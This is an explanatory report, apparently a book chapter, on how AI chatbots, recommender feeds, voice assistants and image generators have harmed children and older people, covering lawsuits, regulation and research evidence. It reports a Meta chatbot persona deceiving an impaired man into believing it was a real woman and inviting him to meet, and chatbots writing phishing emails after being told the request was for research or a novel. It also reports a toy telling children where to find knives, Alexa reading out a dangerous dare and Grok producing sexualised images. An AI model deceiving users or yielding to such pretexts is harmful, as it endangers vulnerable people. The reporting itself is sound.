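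A low failure rate per reply can also mislead. In April 2023 Snap said that only 0.01 per cent of the replies from its chatbot, My AI, had broken its rules. For a child who receives *n* replies, each with a failure rate of *p*, the chance of at least one failure is:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.01 per cent of replies fail and a child receives 3,000 replies in a month, the chance of at least one failure is about 26 per cent. That assumes failures are independent and equally likely in every conversation. They probably cluster in long and distressed conversations, so a few children would see many failures while most would see none.

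Filters can fail on single messages too. In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) found that three versions of Meta's Llama Guard filter missed about half of a set of unsafe education requests, though most of those requests concerned cheating.

### Meta's rules for talking to children

Meta's written rules allowed some of this behaviour, whereas the companies in the lawsuits can say that a model departed from what they intended. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

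Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the passages were mistakes that contradicted its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them. The document is strong evidence of what Meta permitted, but not of how many children had such conversations. In April of that year, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported, based on tests, that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured and unrepresentative, but added restrictions.

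After the Reuters report, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use its general assistant.

### My AI and talking toys

A chatbot might behave much the same even when a user says they are a child. In March 2023, a *Washington Post* columnist told Snapchat's My AI that he was 15 and planning a party, and it advised him on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis. Snap responded by making the user's age available to the chatbot and letting parents see whether their children were using it.

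The UK's Information Commissioner provisionally found in October 2023 that Snap had not properly assessed the risks My AI posed to users aged 13 to 17. It closed the case in May 2024 after Snap carried out a fuller assessment. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department in January 2025, saying it had reason to believe Snap had broken the law or was about to. The FTC published no evidence, and Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who later became its chairman, objected to the referral.

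Chatbots in toys can reach children too young for Snapchat. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of several toys that use AI to hold conversations. The worst was Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. It told testers where to find knives and matches in a home and discussed sexual subjects in detail. The testers also noticed that safeguards tended to work in short exchanges but break down in sessions of ten minutes to an hour. OpenAI had described a similar problem with ChatGPT.

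FoloToy withdrew Kumma, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. The bear was back on sale within weeks, after what FoloToy described as a safety review. Adults carried out these tests and steered some of the conversations towards risky subjects, so the results show what the toys could say, but they don't show how often a four-year-old would hear it. Still, small children do talk to toys for an hour and ask about whatever interests them.

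### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in New Jersey, had been cognitively impaired since a stroke years earlier, and shortly before his death he got lost in his own neighbourhood. In March 2025, when he was 76, he began exchanging Facebook messages with Big sis Billie, a chatbot persona that Meta had originally created with the fashion model Kendall Jenner.

Reuters, which obtained the transcript from his family, reported in August 2025 that the chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly assured him it was a real woman, and invited him to an address in New York. His wife and daughter tried to stop him from going, but he left in the evening to catch a train. He fell near a car park in New Brunswick, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

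Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why its chatbots could claim to be real people. It said only that Big sis Billie was not Kendall Jenner and did not claim to be her. Reuters found nothing in the rules it obtained that barred a chatbot from telling users it was real or proposing a meeting.

The transcript shows that the chatbot invited him, and he left home because of it, which makes this one of the clearer cases. His fall was an accident that could have happened on any journey, which would matter if a court had to decide whether Meta was liable.

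Age is only part of the explanation. Most 76-year-old men would not have gone, and a 40-year-old with the same brain injury might have. But strokes and dementia become more common with age, and a fall that bruises a 40-year-old can kill a 76-year-old. This is a case of age-blind design, because Meta offered a flirtatious character to adults in general and it reached a man who could not reliably tell that it was software. The conversation carried a label identifying it as AI, but he either didn't notice the label or believed the chatbot instead.

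### AI-written phishing emails

A chatbot can also harm older people who never use it, if a criminal uses it to write to them. In September 2025 Reuters and Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, tested whether six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI) would write phishing emails to trick older people into clicking a link or handing over information. The chatbots refused some requests, but most complied after mild persuasion, such as a claim that the emails were for research or a novel.

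The team then sent nine of the emails to 108 older study volunteers in California. About 11 per cent clicked on a link. Five of the nine emails drew clicks, two written by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude. Google said it had retrained Gemini after Reuters described its results, and Anthropic said that using Claude to write scams breaks its rules.

The test shows that ordinary chatbots could produce emails that work on some older people. It can't show much more:

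- With only 108 people, the true rate for similar volunteers could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 18 per cent.
- The team didn't send the emails to younger adults, so the result is no evidence that older people are easier to fool. In an earlier study, Heiding and colleagues divided 101 participants into four groups. In the group that received emails written and personally tailored entirely by AI, 54 per cent clicked on a link.
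- There were no human-written emails to compare with, so the test can't show whether AI made the scams more persuasive or only cheaper to write.
- Clicking a link isn't the same as losing money, though it is often the first step.

The comparison between chatbots is also unreliable, because each wrote only one or a few of the emails and the test was not designed to rank them.

The speed at which chatbots can write scam emails may be the greater danger. A success rate of 11 per cent would limit the damage if a criminal had to write each email by hand, but a chatbot can write thousands of versions in an afternoon. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI. That figure covers every kind of online fraud, and nobody knows how much of it involved AI.

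### How many minors use companion chatbots

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that advises parents, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. It found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. The Pew Research Center later found that nearly a third of American teenagers used some kind of chatbot every day, and 16 per cent did so at least several times a day.

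Much of that use is for homework. In a Pew report of February 2026, only 12 per cent of teenagers said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. This is lower than the 72 per cent figure largely because the questions differed. Only the higher figure includes someone who tried a character on Character.AI once out of curiosity. Even 12 per cent would be more than two million American teenagers.

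### What is known about effects

Many young people report benefits from chatbots. In a survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, 13 per cent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93 per cent of those had found it helpful. In a Stanford study of 1,006 adult students who used the companion app Replika, 3 per cent said, without being asked directly, that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. A shy teenager can also rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot, and one who would never call a helpline might confide in it.

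These are users' own opinions, which are a poor guide here because people tend to rate a chatbot well when it agrees with them. Some of the same surveys also found problems. In the Common Sense Media survey, about a third of the teenagers who used companions said they had discussed something serious with one instead of a person, and a similar share said they had felt uncomfortable about something a companion said or did.

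Experiments provide better evidence, but they have mostly involved adults. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT with 981 adults, those who used ChatGPT most each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have used it more. No comparable trial seems to exist for minors, and one that encouraged 14-year-olds to grow attached to a chatbot would be hard to justify. A trial could ethically ask some heavy users to cut down instead.

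The evidence is therefore consistent with chatbots helping many teenagers slightly and harming a few severely. The average effect across all users could be positive even if the deaths in the lawsuits were preventable.

### What the companies changed

Character.AI made the largest change, announcing in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban took effect a month later. Nolan reports that lawyers for the families criticized the plan as vague and too abrupt for teenagers who were emotionally dependent on the characters. The ban works only if the company can tell which users are under 18, a problem discussed in a later section.

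OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent and a teenager can link their accounts, and the parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory. If the system detects signs of acute distress, trained staff review the case and may notify the parent. This partly addresses the problem the Raines describe. But the teenager has to agree to the link and can end it, although OpenAI tells the parent if that happens. The controls would help least in families like Emma's, which did not know she was using a chatbot.

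### New laws and official action

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. It issued the orders under its power to collect information for studies, without accusing the companies of wrongdoing.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was among the first laws written for companion chatbots. It requires operators to:

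- tell users that they are talking to AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- maintain and publish a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or urging them into sexual conduct

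People injured by a violation of the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Emma's parents are among the first to do so. Google could argue that the law doesn't apply because AI Mode is a search tool, and the law covers only systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The parents could respond that Emma's thousands of messages show AI Mode could do both.

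On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from minors if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He thought it might amount to a ban. New York has required suicide procedures and regular reminders similar to those in SB 243 since November 2025. Washington State passed a companion chatbot law in 2026 that also restricts manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged, and it takes effect in January 2027. In Australia, industry codes in force since March 2026 require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material from children.

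State governments are also using older consumer protection laws. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in early 2026, Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were not, including through the 12+ and 13+ age ratings on its app. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state can show that a safety claim was deceptive without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest thing to prove in the Raines' case.

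The new laws protect older people much less than children. California and New York have no specific provisions for users with dementia or a brain injury. These users get the same notice as any other adult that they are talking to a machine, and Wongbandue already had such a notice on his screen.

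## How have feeds and voice assistants given children dangerous content?

Most feeds choose what to show by predicting what will hold a user's attention, so the same system that shows a child more football clips can also show them more videos about self-harm. Fewer cases involving voice assistants are known. In the best documented one, Alexa read a ten-year-old girl a dangerous dare from the web.

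A feed mostly selects from what other people have posted, whereas the chatbots in the previous section wrote their own replies. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether a company is responsible for what its feed shows children.

### How a recommender chooses a video

A recommender, the software behind a feed, repeats three steps.

1. It predicts how the user will respond to each available video, including how long they will watch.
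2. It combines the predictions into a score and shows the videos with the highest scores.
3. It records what the user does and adjusts its next predictions.

In December 2021 the *New York Times* published a simplified version of TikTok's formula from an internal document:

score = (chance of a like × value of a like) + (chance of a comment × value of a comment) + (expected viewing time × value of viewing time) + (chance of a play × value of a play)

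TikTok sets the values in the formula. Suppose, with invented numbers and leaving out the last term, that a like is worth 10 points, a comment 20 and each second of viewing 1. If a lonely 13-year-old has a 10 per cent chance of liking a football clip, a 1 per cent chance of commenting on it and an expected viewing time of 8 seconds, the clip scores 1 + 0.2 + 8, or 9.2. A video about feeling worthless might have only a 5 per cent chance of a like from her and a 2 per cent chance of a comment. But if she is expected to watch it for 20 seconds, it scores 0.5 + 0.4 + 20, or 20.9, and she sees it first. If she watches to the end, similar videos will score higher next time.

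This calculation is an example of age-blind design because it doesn't use her age. It also can't distinguish between a video she kept watching because she enjoyed it and one she kept watching because it upset her. Companies add separate rules to remove or demote harmful material, and some of those rules do depend on age, but any harmful video they miss is ranked like any other.

Recommenders also suggest people. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from a case described below, quotes internal documents from Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook. In tests in June 2019, Instagram users who followed minors' accounts received recommendations for similar accounts, because the software treated this interest like any other. According to the same document, 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to groomers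 were teenagers. An employee wrote in 2020 that one feature, People You May Know, was responsible for 80 per cent of the connections between adults and minors that broke the rules.

### What got into YouTube Kids

Google launched YouTube Kids in 2015 as an app for young children. Software selected most of its videos from the main YouTube site without a person checking each one. In November 2017 the *New York Times* reported that a three-year-old in Indiana had watched an imitation of the cartoon *PAW Patrol* in which some characters died and one walked off a roof. That month, the writer James Bridle described many similar videos in the essay *Something Is Wrong on the Internet*.

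The makers of these videos put characters' names and popular search phrases in the titles so that the software would associate the videos with genuine cartoons. The thumbnails showed familiar characters, which mattered more to children who couldn't read the titles. Autoplay could then take a child from a real episode to an imitation without another tap. A filter that relies on titles and images can recognise a cartoon character much more easily than it can judge whether what happens to that character is suitable for children.

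A YouTube executive called such videos "the extreme needle in the haystack". He said that, of the videos viewed in the app over the previous 30 days, the company had removed less than 0.005 per cent as inappropriate. That figure counts only the videos YouTube caught, so it can't show how many it missed.

Papadamou and colleagues (2020), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, estimated the risk on YouTube's main site by simulating a toddler who started from a suitable search result and followed ten recommendations in a row. The chance of seeing at least one inappropriate video was 3.5 per cent. Over 20 such sessions, the chance would be about 50 per cent if the sessions were independent.

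YouTube said it would put age restrictions on reported videos that misused family characters, which would keep them out of the children's app. It also closed more than 50 channels and stopped such videos from earning advertising money. In 2018 it began letting parents limit the app to collections that people had chosen, or to videos and channels the parents had approved themselves. Parental approval is probably the most effective of these measures because it doesn't rely on software to recognise a disturbing plot, but it protects only children whose parents switch it on.

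### Alexa and the penny challenge

In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa for a challenge on her family's Echo speaker. She had been doing physical challenges from a teacher's online videos, according to her mother, Kristin Livdahl. Alexa said it had found a challenge on the web that involved touching a coin to a partly inserted plug. Livdahl, who was in the room, shouted at the device to stop. Her daughter was unharmed and said she was too smart to try it.

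The evidence for this single incident is good, because Livdahl posted a screenshot of the answer and Amazon acknowledged the error, which it said it had acted quickly to fix.

Alexa had searched the web for a passage that matched the request and read it aloud. The passage appears to have come from a news article warning about the challenge. If so, Alexa extracted the instructions from the article but left out the warning.

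Two checks could have prevented this. The first is whether a passage is safe to suggest to anyone, since the challenge could also electrocute an adult. The second is who is asking. An assistant can't always tell from a voice that the speaker is a child, but it could refuse to take physical dares from the open web unless it knew the listener was an adult. Unlike a feed, Alexa didn't need to learn anything about the girl before suggesting something dangerous.

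### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In the six months before her death, she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram. Around 2,100 of them (13 per cent, or more than 11 a day) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, had also emailed her suggested images about depression.

In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He found that the content had contributed more than minimally to her death, and that the platforms' algorithms had in some circumstances produced binges of images, videos and text, some of which she had not requested.

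Pinterest's witness accepted that the site had not been safe when Molly used it, and apologised. Meta's witness apologised for some posts that had broken Instagram's rules, but defended others as a way for people to express their feelings.

The coroner's finding is stronger evidence than an allegation, because the coroner examined Molly's accounts and heard the companies' witnesses. But an inquest doesn't decide civil or criminal liability, and "more than minimal" is a much lower standard than "main cause". The 2,100 posts include some she may have sought out herself, so they don't measure how much the recommender contributed.

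Walker wrote to the companies and the government afterwards. He suggested that they consider separate platforms for children and adults, and that the government review how algorithms supply content to children. Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required services to keep suicide and self-harm material out of children's feeds.

### What test accounts see

Researchers usually can't see a child's feed, so they create accounts with a teenager's age, follow a fixed plan for what to watch, and record what the service recommends.

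The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up in Molly's memory, published such a test of TikTok and Instagram in August 2025. The researchers used accounts for an invented 15-year-old girl who had already engaged with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. They classed 97 per cent of the videos Instagram recommended as harmful, and 96 per cent of those on TikTok. Meta disputed the findings and called the method limited. TikTok pointed to its safety settings for teenagers. The test predates the UK's new duties, so it can't show whether those duties work.

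Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes a test with three TikTok accounts in France, each registered to a 13-year-old. The researchers watched videos about sadness or mental health whenever they appeared. Within 15 to 20 minutes, the feeds were almost entirely mental health videos, and up to half of these were sad or depressive. Within 45 minutes, two of the accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts. Amnesty had found a similar pattern in 2023, and Jiao and colleagues cite that earlier finding as a typical case of psychological harm.

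Both tests show how a feed responds to a teenager already interested in distressing material, but not what most teenagers see. They also can't show that youth made a difference, because neither result includes a comparison with an adult's account.

*Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher et al., 2025) compared the videos that TikTok, Instagram and YouTube recommended to accounts registered as aged 13 and 18. The researchers scrolled without choosing anything and rated the videos by hand. On YouTube, 15 per cent of the videos recommended to the 13-year-olds' accounts were harmful, compared with about 8 per cent for the 18-year-olds'. If YouTube's protections for children had worked as intended, the younger accounts should have received a smaller share of harmful videos. The result depends on a small number of accounts and on the raters' idea of harm, so it is better evidence that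 the protections were weak than that YouTube recommends worse videos to children.

### Is a recommendation the platform's own conduct?

In December 2021 TikTok recommended a "blackout challenge" video to Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania. The challenge encouraged people to choke themselves until they passed out. She tried it and died. Her mother sued TikTok, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2022 under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided.

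The Third Circuit revived part of the case in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). It reasoned as follows:

1. Section 230 protects a service only from claims about other people's information.
2. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as the platform's own expression.
3. TikTok's recommendation to Nylah was therefore TikTok's own speech, and Section 230 did not cover it.

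The second step is open to challenge. *Moody* concerned the First Amendment, and the Supreme Court expressly left aside feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A platform's choice to recommend a video can also be its own expression while the video remains someone else's information. A newspaper editor who chooses which letters to print is acting as a publisher, and Section 230 protects online services from liability as publishers. The Second Circuit in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) and the Fourth Circuit in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) held that Section 230 covered Facebook's recommendations.

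The Third Circuit's argument could also hurt plaintiffs. If a recommendation is TikTok's own speech, TikTok loses Section 230 immunity but can claim First Amendment protection. Nylah's mother could answer that the First Amendment doesn't protect recommending a deadly dare to a ten-year-old the company knows is a child, but that would be a new legal question.

### The 2026 trials

The lawyers in this year's trials mostly based their cases on how the companies designed their apps and what they told the public, rather than on any particular post.

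| Case | Outcome in 2026 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Kaley v. Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury found both companies negligent in March | $6 million |
| New Mexico v. Meta, first phase | Jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law in March | $375 million |
| New Mexico v. Meta, second phase | Judge found a public nuisance in August | $567 million |
| States v. Meta, federal court in Oakland | Settled during the trial in August | Up to $17.1 billion |

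Kaley, who is 20, sued Meta and YouTube, claiming that a childhood addiction to social media worsened her mental health problems. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay. The jury found that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, and awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge denied a new trial in June, and Meta and YouTube appealed in July. YouTube had argued that it isn't a social media platform, and both companies had raised Section 230.

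In New Mexico, the jury estimated that 75,000 people under 18 had used Meta's platforms because the company hadn't properly informed them of the risks, and it applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. The evidence included an August 2022 presentation in which Meta reported that 18.3 per cent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. A 2020 presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent on the app. These documents are good evidence of what Meta knew about its users' habits, but weaker evidence that the habits made teenagers ill.

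Judge Bryan Biedscheid then decided the nuisance claim without a jury. He compared the platforms to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment, ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports. Meta said it would appeal and that it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers.

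The judge rejected Section 230 as a defence to liability but gave it considerable weight when choosing the remedy. The Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) describes the order as requiring changes to reduce addictive features. But Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* quotes the judge as leaving infinite scroll and autoplay to legislators, because an order could harm Meta's ability to compete and might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also refused to order any change to the recommendation algorithm, calling the state's proposals "vague and aspirational". Meta must limit under-18s to 90 hours a month, display warnings and restrict its chatbots, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The limit averages three hours a day and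 applies only in New Mexico, and the order gives Meta no deadline. A teenager there could therefore spend less time on Instagram but still see videos chosen by the same algorithm.

The largest sum, $17 billion, came from a settlement that Meta reached without a verdict. In the Oakland trial, more than two dozen states accused Meta of hiding what it knew about harm to young users, and Meta defended its safety practices. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved a settlement with 29 states. Maxwell (2026), in *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement In Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*, puts the number at 47, perhaps by including states outside the federal case. Maxwell adds that a loss could have cost Meta up to $1.4 trillion, so the settlement is not good evidence that Meta expected to lose.

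A second Los Angeles trial, brought by plaintiffs aged 16 and 18, ended during jury selection. Meta settled with the older plaintiff on 30 October, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled with both plaintiffs the following Monday. Thousands of similar lawsuits remain, according to Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026).

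Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects, and that this would make Section 230 meaningless. The objection is stronger for recommendations than for notifications or autoplay, because choosing the next video resembles editing and sending a 13-year-old an alert at 2 a.m. does not. But autoplay would keep few people watching if the videos were dull, so a jury can't entirely separate the feature from the content.

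### Do feeds cause mental illness in adolescents?

Researchers disagree about whether social media harms mental health, and both sides have large studies. Some of the best evidence of harm comes from a natural experiment. Facebook opened to American colleges one at a time between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students before and after it arrived with students at colleges still waiting for it. Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22 per cent of the estimated effect of losing a job. Students didn't choose when their college got Facebook, so a tendency for unhappy people to turn to social media can't easily explain the result. However, the students were mostly adults, and Facebook had no news feed for nearly all of that period.

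Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later. Higher symptoms did not predict more use afterwards. One would expect this order if social media caused some of the symptoms, although a third factor, such as trouble at school, could have caused both.

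By contrast, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. A University of Manchester team led by Qiqi Cheng followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years. It found no evidence that more time on social media led to later anxiety or depression, which contradicts the American result. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2023 that research had not shown that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

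Judge Biedscheid nonetheless found that problematic social media use was a cause of New Mexico's youth mental health crisis. He relied partly on advisories from the US Surgeon General and on expert witnesses. State data showed that major depressive episodes among young people more than doubled in about a decade, but many other things changed in those years. His findings also list abuse, neglect, community violence and a shortage of mental health support in schools. The evidence can reasonably be read as showing that problematic social media use was one cause of the crisis, but not that it was the only one.

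A small average effect can hide serious harm. A change of 0.085 standard deviations could mean that everyone became slightly less happy, or that about one student in 12 got worse by a full standard deviation while the rest didn't change. Most of these studies also measure how long people spend online, not what a recommender shows them, so an hour of football clips counts the same as an hour of videos about suicide. The studies therefore can't settle whether recommended content contributed to Molly Russell's death, or whether Nylah Anderson would have tried the challenge if TikTok hadn't shown it to her.

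Researchers could test the recommender directly by randomly assigning consenting teenagers either to their usual feed or to one that ignores how long they linger on distressing videos, then comparing the two groups' mental health some months later. The companies would have to cooperate, because only they can change the ranking on a large scale.

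## How are image generators used against children?

People who use image generators against children mostly make fake sexual images of them, often from an ordinary photograph of a classmate or relative. The child in the image has usually never used the generator, unlike the victims of chatbots and feeds, who were using the product that harmed them. Parental controls and age checks on the child's accounts can't help, because the person making the image uses a different account.

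### Almendralejo, from discovery to sentence

In September 2023, parents in Almendralejo, a town in south-west Spain, reported that fake nude images of their daughters were circulating in WhatsApp groups. One mother told Reuters that many of the girls had suffered severe anxiety attacks but kept quiet because they feared being blamed, according to Scottish Legal News' *Spain*. The victims' mothers filed a joint complaint, and the police traced the images to other pupils.

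In 2024 a youth court in Badajoz convicted 15 pupils aged 13 to 15 of 20 counts of creating child abuse images and 20 offences against the girls' moral integrity. DailyAI's *Spanish court sentences 15 children for creating AI-generated explicit material* reports that they received a year's probation and had to attend classes on gender equality and responsible use of technology. Because the court treated the facts as proved, the evidence is much stronger than in most cases in this field.

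Spain's data protection agency also investigated and later imposed its first fine over AI-generated sexual images of minors. OECD's *Spain Fines Minors for AI-Generated Sexual Images of Adolescents* (2025), an AI-written summary, says the agency fined "those responsible". The Catalan newspaper Ara, which obtained the decision, suggests that the fine covered only one person and that others could follow.

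A juvenile court tries only minors, so it could not sentence the company that supplied the app. The pupils who made the images were all under 16, so reliable age checks on the app might have stopped some of them, but would not have stopped an adult with the same intention.

### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, and Grok posted the results publicly. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, made Grok.

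The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41 per cent, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, also counted images of men and children. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days and classified them with the help of AI. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, which implies a total of about 3 million.

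CCDH also estimated that 23,338 of the images showed children. Working backwards, that estimate must rest on 101 images in the sample:

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

With so few images, the true total could be from about 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone. Misclassification adds uncertainty, since it is hard to tell from a picture whether someone is 16 or 19. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH also did not look at the original photographs or the requests. It therefore could not tell which images showed real people or who had consented.

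In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material. That goes further than CCDH's data, because CCDH's definition of a sexualised image included people in swimwear, and not every such picture would be illegal. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, reported more serious cases in which people had used Grok's standalone app to generate sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

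X limited the image feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January. On 14 January it said it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The law firm Crowell & Moring says the block applied to all users, but only in places where such images are illegal. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the standalone app reportedly still produced such images.

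Later checks suggest that the changes were incomplete. In February, Reuters reported that its journalists had made 55 requests to Grok using photographs of themselves and colleagues, and that 45 had produced sexualised images. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Both checks concerned adults, so they don't show how well Grok protected children by then.

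### What regulators and courts have done about Grok

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January, The Record reported, and restored access within weeks after X gave assurances. Slower investigations began in Europe. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January and can fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in mid-October, with no findings. By then Ofcom had set aside the question of whether children could see pornography on X, partly because X had fixed a fault in its age checks. The case still covers fake sexual images of children, because those fall under X's duties on illegal content.

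The European Commission opened its own case under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that X had filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could leave a risky feature out of its assessment by treating it as a separate product.

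In the United States, several people are suing Grok's maker, xAI, and Stability AI, which created the image generator Stable Diffusion, over sexual images of them as children. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reports that new plaintiffs joined in July. One, still a minor, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of her at 11, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026). Another proposed class action, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, alleges that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse images, including some that Grok had produced. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

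xAI has tried to put responsibility on users. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that in July the company sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse material, its first lawsuit of this kind. But even if a user is guilty, the company may also have failed to take reasonable precautions, and a court could hold both responsible.

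### What the sexual incidents count

Sexualisation (316) and sexual exploitation (131) are the two most common sexual harms among the 1,331 child-related incidents collected by Jiao and colleagues. Sexualisation covers cases like Almendralejo, where the harm is in how other people see the child depicted.

The boundary between the two labels isn't sharp. Jiao and colleagues also give abuse material made with openly released image models as an example of sexualisation, although many people would call it exploitation, so the combined figure of 447 is more useful than either part. That figure isn't limited to image generators, since a chatbot that sexually exploits a child could fall under the same labels. It also leaves out some sexual cases, because the coders gave each incident only one label for harm to the individual child. If a child died after someone threatened to publish a fake nude,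 they would probably have recorded the death instead of the sexual harm.

An incident is also not a victim. Almendralejo counts once, although the court convicted the pupils on 20 counts of creating abuse images.

Visible cases are over-represented even among the sexual incidents. If someone makes an image and never shares it, the child may never find out, and no database will record it. The collection therefore probably overstates the share of school scandals and understates the share of cases involving an adult acting alone.

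### Why reports are not victims

The IWF and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) publish the best-known figures on AI and child abuse images, but they count different things.

| Organisation | What it counts | Earlier figure | 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWF | AI-generated abuse videos its analysts found and confirmed | 13 in 2024 | 3,440 |
| NCMEC | Reports of suspected abuse material with a link to generative AI | 67,000 in 2024 | More than 1 million |

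The IWF's analysts look at each video and judge whether it is illegal under UK law. They put 65 per cent of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. The count depends on where the analysts search, but a change in searching is unlikely to explain a rise as large as 13 to 3,440. The rise probably reflects how much AI video improved that year. The 3,440 videos could show far fewer than 3,440 children, and some of those children may not exist.

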